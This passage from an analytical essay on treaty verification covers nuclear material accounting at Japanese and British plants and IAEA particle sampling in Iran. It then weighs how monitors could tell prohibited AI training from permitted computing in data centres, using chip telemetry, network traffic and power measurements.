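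The operator's explanation was probably right, but its measurements couldn't prove it. They were uncertain by about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg out of 69 kg. Even if the whole shortfall was dust in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least one significant quantity had gone elsewhere. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it properly, but the operator refused.

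The dispute ended only after the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington organisation that had published Miller's paper, made the shortfall public in May 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 gloveboxes. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report by the anti-nuclear group WISE, quotes a spokesman for the operator as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." The operator shut the plant, replaced the old gloveboxes and recovered the powder, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

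Scrap from decades of fuel research at Tokai caused a similar problem. Press reports in the mid-1990s put its plutonium content at 100 to 150 kg, much of it too impure to measure well from outside the container. The measurements were accurate to about 10 per cent at best, or 15 kg on 150 kg. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which the operator would make the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could sample it properly.

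### The missing 206 kilograms

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which is separate from the fuel plant, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. That was roughly 3 per cent of the total and enough for about 25 bombs. The science ministry denied that anyone could have removed it illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

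Most of this was a shipper-receiver difference, a gap between the calculated amount of plutonium in the spent fuel and the amount the plant measured. An error in the calculations would look like a loss. In April the ministry lowered the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

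The IAEA's own measurements had pointed to the waste years earlier. It had inspected the plant since 1977, but it and Japan agreed only in 1996 that it would take random samples of the liquid waste in the storage tanks. The results, which it gave to Japan in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The operator then improved its methods. Comparing the operator's figures with the inspectors' revealed the error, but only about two decades after the plant opened.

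The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but it is also about 0.9 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, so a systematic measurement error of 1 per cent could account for all of it. Lyman doubted that the ministry could know the other amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is notoriously hard to measure. The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any of the plutonium, and there is no evidence that anyone did, but the accounts alone could not have justified that confidence.

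### The leak at THORP

In the British case the material really had gone missing, though nobody had stolen it. On 20 April 2005 a camera inspection at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, found 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) said that staff had made the leak worse by failing to monitor their instruments. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities).

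Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* traces the leak to a broken pipe connection on the tank used to weigh incoming liquid. The tank hung freely so that staff could weigh it, and it swayed whenever they mixed its contents. A restraint limited the swaying until a change in 1997 removed it, and repeated movement eventually broke the metal. The leak began in August 2004 or earlier, so it lasted at least eight months. Under the plant's safety case, staff were supposed to notice such a leak within days.

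Several other warnings failed first. The float in the gauge that should have measured liquid on the floor was stuck. The gauge had also shown a low-level alarm 85 per cent of the time since 2000, so staff had learned to ignore it. They were supposed to take samples from the floor drains every three months, but between November 2003 and April 2005 they got only one from the drain nearest the problem. That sample, from August 2004, contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but nobody acted on it, partly because the teams were unsure whose job it was.

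In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department finally found an abnormal shipper-receiver difference, and about a month later the camera confirmed the leak. The figures came late partly because staff calculated them only after finishing a batch of fuel, which could take more than a month. The liquid had stayed inside the cell, and staff pumped it back into the plant. A court fined the operator £500,000, and THORP stayed shut until 2007.

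This case supports both sides of the argument about accounting. Accounting revealed a loss that the safety instruments had missed, but detecting it took months, even though it amounted to 20 bombs' worth of plutonium. Lyman was especially critical because the operator and European inspectors had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully working at THORP. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was never meant to track material so closely, and Lyman called the 2001 claim a bluff.

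That may be too harsh, because the liquid escaped on its way into the tank where the plant first measured it. A system that tracked plutonium from that tank onward would not have detected the loss. But the method could then work as designed and still miss a large loss at the entrance to the plant.

Two months before the leak came to light, an audit had reported almost 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the UK Atomic Energy Authority said that this was "within international standards" and that there was no evidence of a real loss. The statement was reasonable for a site that handled so much plutonium, but such assurances carry little information, because at a large plant a real loss of several significant quantities could fall within the same standards.

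### Whether large plants can meet the goals

Critics conclude that nobody can safeguard large reprocessing plants to the IAEA's own goals. Cochran argues that a state with such a plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA lowered its standard to fit the available measurements instead of improving the measurements. They found that the basic uncertainty was 1 per cent in both 1990 and 2001. The 2022 glossary gives the same figure, but an unrevised standard is weak evidence of what the best plants can now do.

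The IAEA's glossary lists accounting as one measure among several, alongside inspections, checks on a plant's design and access to other sites. Plutonium taken from a plant would still have to be made into a weapon, so inspectors also look across the whole country for undeclared facilities that could do this. If the IAEA finds no sign of them, it may reduce its checks at declared plants. Japan's government similarly answered critics by pointing to seals and surveillance. *Data*, from the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, responds that material balances are still the core of the system.

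The IAEA is right that Miller's figure of 246 kg applies to a yearly balance taken on its own, and that a diverter would also have to get past the other measures. But nobody seems to have calculated how likely the whole system is to detect the loss of 8 kg, which weakens the IAEA's reply. Accounting has published error rates, but a camera's chance of catching a diversion is much harder to quantify because it depends on where the camera points and what the diverter does.

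The case for relaxing checks at declared plants also depends on finding hidden ones. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the agency's wider inspection powers could not guarantee that they would be found. In 2005, Lyman regarded the system at Rokkasho as the state of the art. Its designers credit its development to full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator, which inspectors could hardly expect from a government that was diverting plutonium.

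Lovett took a position between the two camps. He believed that frequent balances, better instruments and new statistical tests could reduce the smallest detectable loss to 8 kg, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political. In his account, the IAEA lowered its inspection criteria when its budget fell, then reported each year that it had detected no diversion and that safeguards were effective. Its governing board therefore saw little reason to pay for improvements.

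Accepting more false alarms would be cheaper. Lyman compares this to airport security, where people accept an occasional false alarm to prevent another attack like the one on 11 September 2001. But a false alarm at a reprocessing plant can stop production for weeks and cast suspicion on a government, whereas one at an airport delays people by a few minutes. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who get too many alarms may ignore them or switch them off, much as the staff at THORP ignored their gauge.

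However, the IAEA treats a large MUF as a reason to investigate, not as proof of diversion, and investigating requires less evidence than making an accusation. At Tokai the investigation was weak because, until the shortfall became public, the operator refused to allow the measurement that the IAEA knew would settle the question of the dust.

Even perfect accounts cover only the material a state has declared. To find uranium a state has enriched in secret, inspectors need other evidence, such as microscopic particles on buildings and equipment.

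## Enriched uranium particles in Iran

Processing uranium leaves tiny particles of it on walls, tools and clothing, where they can remain for years. IAEA inspectors collect these particles because they can show what kinds of uranium people have handled in a building, including kinds their government never declared.

### Swipe sampling

Inspectors wipe a surface with very clean cotton cloth and take several swipes from the same area. According to the IAEA's glossary, one inspector handles the cloth while an assistant avoids touching it. The cloths come in kits that staff assemble in a clean room. The team can swipe its own hands and clothes before going in, so analysts can check whether the inspectors brought the uranium with them.

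At the laboratory, analysts can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of its uranium, or they can measure single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. If a cloth held 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60 per cent, the average would be only 1.3 per cent. Measuring the particles one at a time would reveal the highly enriched one.

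Technicians can find particles containing uranium-235 by placing a sample's particles on a detector and exposing them to neutrons. The uranium-235 atoms split and leave tracks that show where those particles are, and a mass spectrometer then measures each one. Another method fires a beam of charged atoms at a particle and sorts the atoms it knocks off by mass. A particle this small weighs roughly five trillionths of a gram but contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure. The most sensitive instruments also measure rare uranium isotopes, which can help link a particle to its source.

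Such sensitive methods also pick up innocent contamination, such as a particle carried in on second-hand equipment or a visitor's shoes. The particle is still enriched uranium, so repeating the measurement won't expose the false alarm. Inspectors also can't tell much from one particle about how much uranium was present. At a declared plant, they take early samples as a baseline, ask the government to explain anything that doesn't match it, and then have to test the explanation.

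### Contaminated centrifuge parts

In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and later at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran had declared no such uranium. It said the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad through middlemen. Iran had previously said it developed its centrifuges without foreign help, so inspectors had good reason to doubt the new account.

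Inspectors could test Iran's explanation, however, because if the parts had been contaminated when Iran bought them, similar parts from the same supplier should carry similar particles. In 2005 another country sent centrifuge parts to Vienna for swiping. The IAEA did not name the country, but news reports identified it as Pakistan. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended, "on balance", to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin. It could not reach a definite conclusion about all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

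This wording was suitably cautious. The match would have been a surprising coincidence if the particles had come from secret enrichment in Iran, but it could not rule out that Iran had also bought some enriched uranium from the same supplier. Although most of the highly enriched particles probably had an innocent source, Iran admitted in October 2003 that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye, which it had earlier denied.

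### Near-weapons-grade particles at Fordow

In January 2023 inspectors took swipe samples at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran said it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Some particles in the samples contained 83.7 per cent uranium-235, close to the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons. The inspectors had also just discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them.

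Iran blamed the particles on unintended fluctuations, either when it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow in late 2022 or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible, because centrifuges can briefly enrich gas further when they receive less of it than usual. Such an overshoot would leave particles but hardly any other material at the higher level, whereas sustained production would leave a stock. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2023 that Iran had not accumulated uranium enriched to the higher level.

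In May 2023 the IAEA said that the information Iran had provided about the particles at Fordow was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation, and that it had no further questions at that stage. This conclusion was weaker than the one in 2005, when the IAEA had evidence that supported Iran's account. This time it had only found no contradiction, and a brief, deliberate trial of higher enrichment might have left the same particles.

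### Particles at undeclared sites

Inspectors had less evidence at four places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin" at all three, meaning that people had processed the uranium. They did not sample the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had already thoroughly cleared it.

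In 2023 the IAEA accepted that an old foreign-run mine might explain the particles at Marivan. However, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that the IAEA still counts Marivan, along with Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, as part of an undeclared nuclear programme that the agency says ran until the early 2000s.

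The IAEA also concluded that Iran had used Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme, then moved it somewhere unknown. Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based abroad, reported that some of the particles there were enriched to as much as 19 per cent. The IAEA had no assessment of where those particles had come from.

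In its reply to the IAEA's findings, Iran said its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a "malicious act" had contaminated the sites. A hostile intelligence service could scatter uranium dust, and a swipe sample can't show who left a particle. But planted dust would not explain why someone emptied the site at Turquzabad, or where the contents went. The agency did not find Iran's explanations for Turquzabad and Varamin technically credible.

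There was also a gap in Iran's accounts for experiments with uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden from inspectors.

### The Board's finding in June 2025

Grossi reported all this on 31 May 2025 to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that decide whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In its resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It separately found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons.

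In its statement about diversion, the Board described what inspectors have been unable to establish. It did not find that Iran had diverted anything. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to provide the records and access that inspectors need, so their continued uncertainty can count against Iran, whereas a criminal court would treat it as a reason to acquit.

The IAEA's standard, like the OPCW's "reasonable grounds" standard, makes it harder for a government to avoid a finding by withholding evidence. But an innocent state could also fail to meet it if the state had lost old records or couldn't explain contamination it hadn't caused. Besides citing unexplained particles, the Board accused Iran of cleaning up locations and giving inaccurate explanations, in a pattern that suggested concealment.

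The resolution passed with 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025). DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it and that two members did not vote. Only a little over half of the Board's 35 members supported the finding, although all of them had the same evidence.

The Board said the matter was within the competence of the UN Security Council, but it postponed a formal report to the council. Diplomats said such a report would require another resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the council in February 2006. On 10 June 2026 it repeated the 2025 findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant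 provisions* (2026), by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, but again postponed the report to the council.

### What inspectors can verify after two wars

On the day of the 2025 resolution, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The next day, when inspectors planned to visit it, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States attacked three of the sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

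Inspectors regained some access that autumn. In November the IAEA (2025) said they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged. But Iran ended the agreement that allowed those visits on 20 November, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (Grossi, 2026), lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, but inspectors reached only those at the Bushehr nuclear power station in the period it covers. The IAEA could not verify the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or whether enrichment had stopped. Since February 2021 it had had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so it did not know how many Iran had. Little had changed by November, when Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections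 resume* that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter.

The greatest concern is Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which the IAEA estimated was 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Liechtenstein (2026) pointed out in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* that inspectors should normally check such material every month. By November 2026, they had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

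The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is that seals and cameras normally provide, so inspectors will have to find the uranium and measure it again. The bombing will make this harder, because it has created an innocent explanation for almost any shortfall. If a tenth of the highly enriched uranium were missing, which would be about one significant quantity, it might be under rubble or in a secret store.

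Satellite images are a poor substitute for access. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The vehicles could have been there for repair work or to move the uranium, and images of the entrance can't show which.

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA said in a confidential report in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels.

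Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran has been bombed twice, which gives it an obvious innocent reason not to reveal where its uranium is. But its refusal leaves the uranium unverified, and the IAEA holds that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. For 2025, the agency couldn't draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared material.

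### The search for undeclared plants

Inspectors looking for a secret plant don't have a list of containers to sample at random, as they do when checking declared material. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives them access to more places and information. They used it to visit Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities unless Iran applies the protocol. The protocol also allows sampling across a wide area, but only after the agency's Board has approved the method and procedures.

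Even with full access, nobody knows how likely inspectors are to find a secret plant. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They say a full set of measures at declared plants can reduce the chance of missing a diversion to 10 per cent. But a secret plant could be anywhere in a country, and it is not clear which clues would reveal it. They discuss four ways to estimate the chance of missing a secret plant.

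The simplest assumption is that it is also 10 per cent if inspectors use every available measure, such as searching public sources. The team concedes that this figure would be almost impossible to validate, so it seems little better than a guess.

Another way to estimate the share of violations that inspectors miss is to divide the number missed in past cases by the total number of violations. The team says that there are few known cases. A worse problem is that undiscovered violations can't be counted, so the estimate will be too low.

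Bayes' theorem can combine clues, but it needs a starting probability that the state has a secret plant. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely to appear if the state has such a plant as if it does not. The clue would then raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. To avoid discrimination, the IAEA would have to use the same starting probability for every state, which the team admits would hardly be realistic.

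The last approach divides the agency's work into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and sharing information. If inspectors had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the evidence at each stage, they would miss the plant about 41 per cent of the time. The approach could show the agency where to improve, but someone would still have to estimate the chance of error at every stage.

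A secret weapons programme gives inspectors several chances to detect it, because it needs uranium, a plant to convert it and a plant to enrich it. Listner and colleagues calculate the chance of missing every step by multiplying the chances of missing each one. If inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of missing each of the three steps, they would miss all three only about 34 per cent of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a government that is good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding the others.

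## Telling prohibited AI training from permitted computing

Monitors of an agreement to limit AI training would have to check the data centres that states declare and search for any that states hide, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium plants. At a declared data centre, they could count the chips and measure the electricity going in, but they could not determine from this whether the chips were training a forbidden model or doing permitted work.

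### Where proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international limits on AI. Four set compute thresholds, and the highest ban starts at a thousand times the compute of the lowest. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues put the ban at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* put it at 10²⁷ and would require a licence from 10²⁵. The draft treaty also has a lower limit of 10²³ for post-training (further training of an existing model).

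The more chips a training run uses, the sooner it crosses a threshold. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Monitors enforcing the lowest limit would have far less time to notice a violation.

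The European Union's threshold for extra duties, 10²⁵ operations, shows that such a number can quickly become outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the existing threshold would catch too many models that probably posed no systemic risk. But if better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

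### Permitted work that looks like training

The most common look-alike is inference. When someone sends a chatbot a question, the model first processes the whole question at once. This stage, known as prefill, can use a chip's arithmetic units as heavily as training does. The model then produces the answer piece by piece, and the chip spends much of this stage waiting for data from its memory.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be distinguished from other work by the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 varieties of non-training work on one type of chip, 101 (35 per cent) fell within the range for training. Prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, sometimes matched training almost exactly. Monitors therefore need to look at how a chip's activity changes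 over time.

Permitted training runs are even harder to tell from forbidden ones, because a chip does the same things in both. They differ in how many chips they use and how long they last. AI companies also use many of their chips for experiments, most of which presumably stop long before reaching any threshold.

Simulations of weather or molecules, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering can run on the same chips as AI training. Some of these programs also repeat the same steps, as training does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that some inference is repetitive too, for example on servers that only do prefill or servers that test a model on a large batch of questions. In their measurements, even a chip's own power controller produced a regular ripple.

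### Reinforcement learning and heavier use of inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Generating the attempts is inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes the method as a large amount of inference paired with a small amount of traditional training. Monitors watching the chips might therefore see mostly inference during a prohibited training run.

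Erben and colleagues say the boundary between training and use is rapidly disappearing. DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the computation for its R1 model on post-training. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones, and some models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, without further training.

Telling training from other computing requires a definition of training as well as a way to measure it. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing a model's weights, unless the rules specifically exclude it. Under such a rule, generating a million answers for customers would not count towards the threshold, but generating the same answers as training data might. The chips do identical work in both cases, so measuring their activity could not distinguish the two. Legality would depend on purpose,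 as it does with a toxic chemical, and monitors would have to find out where the answers went.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments focused on training because, for a time, AI systems got their abilities from it. It reviews 20 ways to govern inference instead and finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that these tools provide much less coverage of capable actors who refuse to cooperate.

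Limits on training have some value despite these concerns, because most developers still begin with one very large conventional run, which a ban could cover. But a developer could then improve the model considerably in ways that monitors would struggle to notice, and the draft treaty's separate limit on post-training would be its hardest part to enforce.

### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of undeclared computing: secret work in a data centre that monitors know about, and work in a data centre that they don't know about. To rule out the first kind, monitors have to confirm that the declared work is genuine and that the chips did nothing else.

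They propose six sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images would supplement these. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering could start with little preparation. The chip features, interception devices and sensors need much more engineering work before monitors can rely on them, because a determined state could probably get around the current versions.

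A state would begin by declaring what its chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and monitors check it. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the rate used above, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 H100 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out a run of that size. Idle time and crashed jobs could easily exceed the remainder, so the operator would have to document those too.

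For declared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two estimates of the computation, one based on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and the other on the size of the model and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 18 days on 10,000 H100s. If the chips had run for 60 days, the developer would have to explain the difference, which could have innocent causes such as failed attempts or inefficient software.

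Monitors could also re-run samples of the declared work and compare the results. Suppose false entries covered 0.8 per cent of a year's work, about enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ operations at this data centre. If monitors divided the work into equal pieces and re-ran 373 of them at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one falsely declared piece. Their chance of detecting the false entries would be the same if re-running such a piece always exposed it. A correctly declared piece can also fail the check, because the same AI job may give slightly different results each time. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation among the problems to solve.

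Re-running a job confirms that it produces the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else at the same time. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining re-runs with sensors that estimate the total amount of computing. Re-running also requires the operator to hand over valuable code and data, so the monitors need a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak them.

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for them. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch them off, and monitors would check that they stayed off.

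### Traffic between chips

Network records show one of the clearest differences between training and inference. In a large conventional training run, many copies of a model work on different data and combine their changes to the weights, so they exchange huge amounts of data. In inference, each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the data sent between two connected computers with four chips in total. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering text questions. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed an alarm at 1 megabyte a second, which is only a narrow margin above that peak.

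Compliant operators would still have set it off at times, because loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit. Monitors could allow for this, since loading is rare and moves data in only one direction. A more serious problem is that an operator could easily falsify the traffic figures, because they came from software on the monitored computers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning, or new ways of training with less communication, might undermine the distinction. Results from four chips can't establish how a commercial data centre would behave, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

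### An experiment with nine chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari asked whether monitors could recognise training from the readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. They recorded nine of these once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the computer. None of them reveals a model's weights or its training data.

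The 1,404 runs used nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a powerful data centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and rendering. The training ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Altogether the runs took about 117 chip-hours.

The team cut the records into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They trained a random forest of 400 decision trees to label each window as AI training or not. To test the method, they split the runs into five groups and scored each group with a forest trained on the other four, so no forest was tested on windows from a run it had been trained on.

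The forest labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of AI training windows, with a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. It was worse at detecting some work that the team had disguised.

These rates apply to each 30-second window, not to a whole run. A chip doing permitted work all day fills 2,880 windows, so a 3.06 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a day. If the errors were random, monitors could remove most of them by waiting for several alarms in a row. It seems more likely that certain kinds of work cause most of the errors, in which case some innocent customers would set off alarms all day and others never would.

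The high share of training runs also makes the results look better. About 62 per cent of the runs were training, and 97.4 per cent of the windows that the forest flagged were training. If only one window in 1,000 were training and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3 per cent of the flagged windows would be training.

The method carried over well to new hardware. When the team trained the forest without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99 per cent, whichever model was left out. Monitors might therefore not have to collect new examples for each new chip, at least from the same manufacturer. But the team did not test machines with more than eight chips or inference services handling many users at once, and such services would be a large part of the background activity in a real data centre.

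All of this assumes the readings are genuine. The chip reports them through software that the data centre's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say monitors would need a protected way to read the values, digital signatures to show that nobody had replaced them in transit, and proof that the monitoring software itself was unaltered. Until such protections exist, the experiment is more useful to a cloud company watching its customers than to a government watching a rival.

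### Measuring from outside the chip

Monitors could avoid relying on the chip's own readings by attaching a sensor to its power cable. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cables feeding an H200, a newer relative of the H100, and measured changes in the current about ten million times a second. An operator can't alter the probe's recordings, and would have to change the computation itself to mislead monitors. But monitors would need access to the building, and probably a continuous presence there.

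They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easiest to distinguish when the chip updated the weights, a step that is limited by memory speed and draws less power. The 97 per cent figure also comes from an unrealistic mix, since more than half of the recordings (510) were of training.

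A later test showed that such a classifier can badly misjudge unfamiliar innocent work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two published versions of the classifier to new recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled every window of prefill as training, while the other did so for only 2.4 per cent of windows. Nothing in the classifiers' output indicated which result to expect. The new recordings differed from the originals in several ways, so the test is not a fair measure of the classifiers' accuracy, but monitors would face similar differences in practice.

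Kimpson's own method checks whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. It learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm for anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training counted in the test, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The true false alarm rate during inference could therefore be as high as about six an hour.

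An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm sounded almost continuously during undeclared scientific and other non-AI work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the examples of declared work, the method flagged all prefill. An honest company that forgot to list an activity would therefore look like a violator, although the error would at least be obvious. Other faults in the examples can make the method miss training without any sign of trouble, so monitors would have to supervise the recording of examples and regularly test the system with known training.

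The test used one chip and a tiny model. In a large data centre, monitors might prefer a single meter on the main power supply. During large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this cycle and wrote software to follow it as its speed drifted. The software detected undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of the five-minute windows that contained it, and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without training.

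At that rate, an innocent data centre would produce about three false alarms a day. The team reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days by combining the evidence from each whole day. But they had to invent their own model of inference power, and they have not checked it against a real data centre. Permitted fine-tuning, or any training below the threshold, would also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle alone doesn't show how large a run is, which a compute threshold depends on.

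### Whether coarse measurements reveal enough

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that monitors could use measurements such as power consumption to classify a chip's work if a well-resourced state was trying to mislead them. The later experiments weaken this objection but don't remove it, because they show that ordinary training is easy to recognise, while states would want monitoring mainly because of unusual cases.

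Measuring the amount of computing is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. For A100 chips, the worst case was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which means the reading alone ruled out almost nothing. Re-running the declared work and imposing further restrictions reduced the figure to about 6 per cent.

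Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the threshold. If the same figure applied to 10,000 H100s running at full speed for a year, the hidden work could reach about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times the draft treaty's limit but only a fiftieth of the 10²⁷ in the more permissive proposals.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that physics helps the monitor. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, because working out how to change the weights takes twice as much as the processing itself. They are right that nobody can hide the energy this extra computation uses without doing less training, but a monitor who sees only the energy doesn't know how much text the chips processed. A busy inference service could use as much energy as a slower training run.

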